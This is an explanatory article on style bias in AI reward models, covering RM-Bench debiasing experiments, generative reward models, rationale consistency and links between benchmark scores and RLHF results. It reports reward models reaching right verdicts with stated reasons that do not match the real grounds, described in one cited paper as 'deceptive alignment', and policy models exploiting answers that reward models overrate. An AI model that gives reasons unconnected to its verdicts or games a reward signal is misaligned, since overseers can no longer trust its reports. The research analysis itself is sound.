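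In GRM, the regression made the three accuracies almost equal, at 69.5% on Easy, 70.2% on Normal (down from 71.5%) and 67.0% on Hard. Removing the style bonus without changing the content gap would give roughly this result. It doesn't prove that length was the whole cause, because RM-Bench's Markdown answers are also its longest, so correcting for length also removes much of the average effect of formatting. The same procedure overcorrected FsfairX, raising Hard Accuracy to 80.1% and lowering Easy Accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%.

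### Retraining on reweighted data

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 preference pairs. They then estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench, a quantity they call a susceptibility. To estimate it, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained network and checked whether the loss on that pair rose and fell with the loss on each part of the benchmark. They then solved for weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and trained again from the start. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, which they implemented by swapping the chosen and rejected responses.

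Over five training runs, Hard Accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points, while Easy Accuracy fell by 14.0 and Normal Accuracy by 1.5. The prompts, answers and starting network were unchanged, so this shows more directly than the Tulu comparison that the training signal shapes style bias. However, RM-Bench's own losses determined the weights, so the benchmark was not an independent test of the result.

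The weights also lowered Easy Accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the harmless safety prompts, where the right choice is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer is preferred to a short refusal. The procedure had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, partly because they look like examples of length bias. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the overall gain on Hard. Length and quality go together in these pairs, so a method that pushes against length can also weaken a useful training signal.

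On code, Hard Accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%, and Easy Accuracy stayed at 73%. Wang and colleagues also tried a version with a separate target for each domain and the strongest adjustment for code, but Hard Accuracy there rose by only 2.1 points, with a standard error of 2.2. These experiments therefore leave most of the style bias in code unexplained. Length may matter less in code because the long and short versions of a program differ much less in length than the chat answers do.

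### Editing the last layer

BIASREDUCER, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, changes only the final layer. That layer turns the network's last internal vector *h* into a score by multiplying it with a weight vector *w*. For each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery, they trained a detector and computed the direction *C* in which *h* tends to move when the attribute increases. They then removed part of *w* along that direction:

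$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

With λ = 0 the score doesn't change, and with λ = 1 it no longer responds to movement along *C*. They used separate preference data to choose the λ that changed scores the most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a fixed limit. They decided which attributes to correct on a new benchmark using its answers and the model's original scores, but not the benchmark's labels.

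Hard Accuracy rose in all five reward models tested, by 8.3 points on average. Two methods that involved further training raised it by 4.2 and 2.0 points. The average gain was 18.7 points in chat, 11.3 in code and 7.1 in mathematics. These results are all on Hard pairs, so they don't show whether the models detected errors better or gave a smaller bonus for style.

InternLM2-7B-Reward shows why that distinction matters. Its mathematics score fell slightly, from 66.8% to 65.9%, while its code score rose from 24.9% to 38.0%. In the 2024 tables, this model had little style bias in mathematics, so the edit had little to remove. In code, it had a large style bias and a Normal Accuracy of exactly 50.0%. A model that can't tell working programs from broken ones can still gain up to 25 points on Hard if it loses its preference for elaborate answers, because it would then be guessing and would get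 about half the pairs right.

### The errors that remain

The table shows six of these experiments, with the scores before and after each change.

| Reward model and change | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, ten formatting features off | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| Skywork 8B, average difference subtracted | 88.9 → 20.8 | 74.9 → 54.0 | 47.3 → 81.5 |
| GRM 2B, neurons fixed at median | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 |
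| GRM 2B, length regression | 86.7 → 69.5 | 71.5 → 70.2 | 45.7 → 67.0 |
| FsfairX, length regression | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Apart from the crude subtraction, every method in the table changed Normal Accuracy by no more than two points, even when Hard Accuracy rose by 30. Some experiments outside the table lowered Normal Accuracy more, such as the one on Tulu 3, where it fell by 10 points. These methods change how much style counts but don't make the reward model better at recognising errors, and the largest gain in Normal Accuracy in the table is 0.4 points.

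The finer version of the reweighting by Wang and colleagues is an apparent exception, since Normal Accuracy in chat rose by 4.5 points. But the wrong chat answers are longer on average, so a weaker preference for length would raise this score even if the model were no better at detecting factual errors. Normal Accuracy in mathematics and code didn't improve.

Making the reward model larger helped only a little. Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma 2 on the same unweighted data, and Normal Accuracy was 67.2% with 2 billion parameters, 70.6% with 9 billion and 71.2% with 27 billion. Hard Accuracy rose by less than 3 points. Size made more difference in the Tulu series. Normal Accuracy for the classifier trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings, rose from 48.1% with 13 billion parameters to 64.8% with 70 billion. But the 13-billion version was the worst model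 in the 2024 comparison, so it had more room to improve than the others.

Many of the errors that reward models miss can be detected. DeepSeek-R1 ranked 72.7% of the code pairs correctly, compared with 59.4% for the best reward model in 2024. R1 reasons at length before giving a verdict, whereas a classifier must score an answer in a single pass, without working through a program step by step. That could explain why classifiers miss bugs like the rounding error, but R1 is also much larger and newer than most classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The debiasing experiments don't isolate it either, because none of them changes how a reward model checks an answer. Training that rewards only correct verdicts might change this.

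## What higher scores mean for judging and for training

Unlike the debiasing methods, generative reward models have raised Normal Accuracy as well as Hard Accuracy. These models write out reasons before choosing the better answer. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists the scores of the largest *RM-R1* model, which has 32 billion parameters, as 89.5% on Easy, 85.4% on Normal and 76.7% on Hard. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model of 2024, had almost the same Easy Accuracy (89.0%) but only 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. The RM-R1 model therefore catches more errors and has a smaller style bias.

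### Where the gains are

Later generative models have scored a little higher. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) reports 87.1% for a reward model trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.7% for a model with only 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.3% overall and 80.2% on Hard in the results that Liu and colleagues added to their repository.

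| Reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B classifier (2024) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.2 | 93.6 | 72.7 | 90.7 | 85.3 |
| GRAM-R², 8B | 76.0 | 89.8 | 80.6 | 96.2 | 85.7 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 30B | 74.9 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 87.1 |

The model in the last row scored 35 points higher in mathematics than Skywork did in 2024 and 30 points higher in code, but only 5 points higher in chat. Chat is the domain with the deliberately inserted factual errors, so it most closely matches the problem in the Schrödinger example. The 5-point difference is also hard to distinguish from noise because there are so few chat items.

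A likely reason for the difference is that reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer. A model can redo a calculation or trace a program line by line, but it must already have stored how many cruciate ligaments a knee has. DeepSeek-R1 has the best chat score in the table, and with 671 billion parameters it probably stores more facts than the others.

An experiment by Wang, Mu and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a classifier and a generative reward model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same labelled pairs. The classifier scored 76.0% and the generative model 79.2%. For their full method, they used 40,500 pairs with human explanations to train a separate model to write reasons for a given label. The reward model then learned from about a million labelled pairs with reasons written by this separate model. In each of three further rounds, the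 reward model labelled 500,000 new pairs, the separate model added reasons, and the reward model trained again. The full method scored 8.7 points higher than the plain generative model in mathematics and 8.1 higher in code, but only 1.2 higher in chat. These gains may not come entirely from reasoning, because the full method also adds data, and the new data came from Stack Exchange, which has many technical questions.

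Familiarity with the test problems may also have raised scores. RM-Bench takes its mathematics prompts from the public MATH benchmark and its code prompts from HumanEvalPack, and a model that has seen a problem with its solution can recognise the right answer without checking the work. Measuring this effect would take new problems written after the models were trained. Familiarity from the base model's original training can't explain all of the improvement, because the classifier in the *GRAM-R²* experiment and the 2024 Skywork model both started from Llama 3.1 8B, yet the newer classifier scored 78.3% in mathematics against Skywork's 60.6%, and 70.1% in code against 54.5%. However, the newer classifier's preference data could have included some of the test problems.

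### Classifiers have caught up

Reasoning isn't necessary for a high score. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight classifiers with the ordinary pairwise loss and focused on the preference data. They gathered 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators labelled a small part under strict rules that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and to run code. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

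The team repeated this for eight rounds, each time targeting the current reward model's mistakes. If the model ranked a human-labelled pair incorrectly, they retrieved eight similar pairs for labelling. If it ranked the pair correctly with probability *p*, they retrieved 8(1 − *p*) similar pairs, rounded up, so they retrieved only one for a pair it ranked correctly with 90% confidence.

Their classifier based on Qwen3-8B scored 82.6% on RM-Bench, close to the score of the much larger RM-R1. Wang, Liu and colleagues call their 87.1% state of the art, but the only classifiers in their comparison are two Skywork models from 2024. The later Skywork model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet list at 93.5% on Hard may do better. Its overall score would be below 87.1% only if its Easy and Normal scores averaged less than 84%.

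Two papers from November 2026 have the same weakness. For generative models trained from Qwen3-8B, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 75.7% in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report 76.1% in *RIGHTDIFF*. *RIGHTDIFF* says that its model surpasses all open-source reward models, yet the Skywork classifier trained from the same Qwen3-8B scores 6.5 points higher on RM-Bench. Differences in scoring may explain part of that gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues give InternLM2-20B-Reward 72.1%, compared with 68.3% in the 2024 paper, and weighting every item equally would explain about three points of that difference.

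### Two very different scores for DeepSeek-R1

Wang, Liu and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at 72.8%, more than 12 points below its score in the RM-Bench repository. They copied the number from *GRAM-R²*, where it is the score for R1-0528, a later version of the model. R1-0528 scores almost the same as the original on safety, but 19 points lower on mathematics and 22 points lower on code, where it scores 51.0%.

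The newer version is unlikely to be that much worse at judging code, since the same table gives it 92.9% on the code part of JudgeBench, another test of models as judges. A difference in procedure is more plausible. The prompt in the repository lets R1 declare a tie, but the scoring code there counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as an error. If R1-0528 was as accurate as the original whenever it picked a winner, ties or missing verdicts in about 30% of code comparisons and 21% of mathematics comparisons would produce the lower scores. A limit on output length could cause missing verdicts if it cut off long reasoning. These explanations are guesses, and the actual cause isn't established.

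Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reported scores vary by a similar amount, from 61.0% in *GRAM-R²* to 74.5% in the table by Liu, Zeng and colleagues. When a general-purpose model is the judge, a gap of several points between papers is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The choice of R1 score also changes how much the specialised training seems to achieve. The 87.1% model leads R1 by 14.3 points if we use R1's lower score, but by only 1.8 points if we use the score from the repository.

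### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

RM-Bench checks only which answer a reward model prefers. Because generative reward models also write down reasons, Wang, Liu and colleagues could test whether those reasons match the ones people give. (One of the authors, at Alibaba's Qwen team, is called Yantao Liu. An older author listing, *Yantao Liu*, puts this paper together with papers by RM-Bench's Tsinghua co-authors, but the current page, *Yantao Liu*, points to other people with the same name, so this may not be the Liu who led RM-Bench.)

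They started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explain their preferences. They had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, concrete reasons and kept the examples with three to seven of them. The model under test lists its five most important reasons and then gives a verdict. Another language model scores how well each of these reasons matches each human reason, from 0 to 1. Each reason can be used in only one match, so a single vague remark can't count several times. With *S* for the highest total that such a matching can reach and |*H*| for the number of human reasons, the agreement over *N* examples is

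$$\text{Rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Annotators preferred the second answer, mainly because the first never names the game and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer. o3's reasons matched three of the annotators' four, but o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini praised the emoji and clear labels, and accepted the heading "Under 100 Characters" without counting the characters. RM-Bench is designed to expose this kind of style-based judgement, which in this case still led to the right verdict.

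The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. That doesn't mean 60% of its reasons were wrong, because valid reasons that the annotators didn't mention don't count toward the score. The measure seems fairly stable. Replacing the language model that does the matching barely changed the scores, and the models ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing examples from other annotators.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then used the matches as a training signal:

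$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct verdict}]\times\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P(k)\,m_k$$

Here *m*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the model's *k*-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*k*) is the share of its first *k* reasons that match. With four human reasons, matches in first and third place score (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42, while matches in fourth and fifth place score about 0.16. A response with the wrong verdict scores 0, however good its reasons are. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

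For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward for the verdict only. This lowered agreement with human reasons from 0.251 to 0.211, while the combined reward raised it to 0.372. Verdict-only training also raised the share of reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%. Both verdict-only models still scored above 83% on RM-Bench, so a high score doesn't show that a reward model's stated reasons are sound.

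The improvement from the combined reward is less general than the decline from verdict-only training. The training reasons and the main test both come from HelpSteer3. On the creative-writing examples, the combined reward raised agreement only from 0.239 to 0.253, while verdict-only training lowered it to 0.168. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the problem "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. They found shortcuts and poor explanations, which can arise without such goals.

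The same decline appears in the November 2026 papers. In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' experiment, verdict-only training raised accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered agreement with human criteria from 30.2% to 27.4%. Chen, Huang and colleagues report that accuracy barely changed while the share of the human evidence that the model mentioned fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. The two papers share a first author and also test on HelpSteer3, so their confirmation is only partly independent. RM-Bench scores don't reliably reflect the decline either. Verdict-only training raised the score from 72.1% to 73.2% in Chen, Zhao and colleagues' experiment and lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% in Chen, Huang and colleagues'.

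Better reasons appear to help in RLHF. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained one policy model with the verdict-only reward model and another with the combined version, then tested both on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts. On creative writing, the policy model trained with the combined version scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the other. On the other hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The two 30B reward models differed by only 2.2 points on RM-Bench.

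### How well RM-Bench predicts training results

Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that RM-Bench "strongly correlates" with policy model performance. The main evidence comes from the same four Tulu 2.5 classifiers as the comparison of training data. Each had been used to train a policy model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same base model and settings. The team compared the classifiers' RM-Bench scores with the policy models' results on mathematics and reasoning, code, and safety tasks. They found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), which they call moderate in the body of the paper. For RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

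Both p-values are consistent with 12 data points, the number that four reward models in three domains would give. If the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The data therefore can't show that RM-Bench predicts training results better than RewardBench. The real uncertainty is larger because each reward model supplies three of the points.

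Liu and colleagues also used Hard Accuracy for mathematics and safety, where they expected answers to vary in style, but Normal Accuracy for code, where they expected a consistent style. Their reasoning is sensible, but with only four reward models, the choice of score can change the correlation considerably. The correlation for code is especially doubtful because all four models scored close to chance there. The team standardised the scores, which made the small differences between the models on code, which may be mostly noise, as large as the differences in the other domains.

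Liu and colleagues tested style separately with the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, which can adjust its results for length and Markdown. Policy models relied less on style when their reward models had higher Hard Accuracy in chat. They found the same pattern for length on AlpacaEval, using the RM-Bench pairs with a concise correct answer and a detailed wrong one. A reward model with a strong style bias would plausibly pass it on to the policy model. But with four models, even a perfect match between the two rankings would happen by chance one time in 24.

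In Best-of-N selection, reward models with higher RM-Bench scores chose better answers on HumanEval and MATH. Part of this relationship is expected, because RM-Bench's math and code prompts come from MATH and an extension of HumanEval. The result shows that the scores also predict how well a reward model chooses among answers from another model, Tulu 2 13B, but not whether they do so for new kinds of problems.

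Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the correlation may not hold with other base models, training algorithms or settings. They also note that the reward model is only one influence on the outcome. This account of the evidence is more accurate than the abstract's.

### Why Best-of-N is easier to predict than RLHF

Later work suggests that benchmark scores predict Best-of-N results better than RLHF results. Malik and colleagues (2025) found that scores on *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, predicted Best-of-N results well, but that RLHF results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy model came from the same model family. A reward model with a top benchmark score can therefore still be a poor choice for training a particular policy model.

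Best-of-N resembles a benchmark because the reward model ranks a fixed set of answers, but the method can still fail when the set is large. *GRAM-R²* reports that the 2024 Skywork model chose worse programs on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, as the number of candidates grew. A larger set is more likely to include a wrong program with features that the reward model overrates. Skywork's score of only 57% on RM-Bench's Normal Accuracy in code was some warning of this.

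In RLHF, the policy model also changes its answers in response to the scores, so a kind of bad answer that the reward model overrates can become more common, even if it was too rare to affect a benchmark average. *R-Align* (Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a severe case in which two generative judges had similar benchmark scores, but the policy model's quality collapsed after training with one of them.
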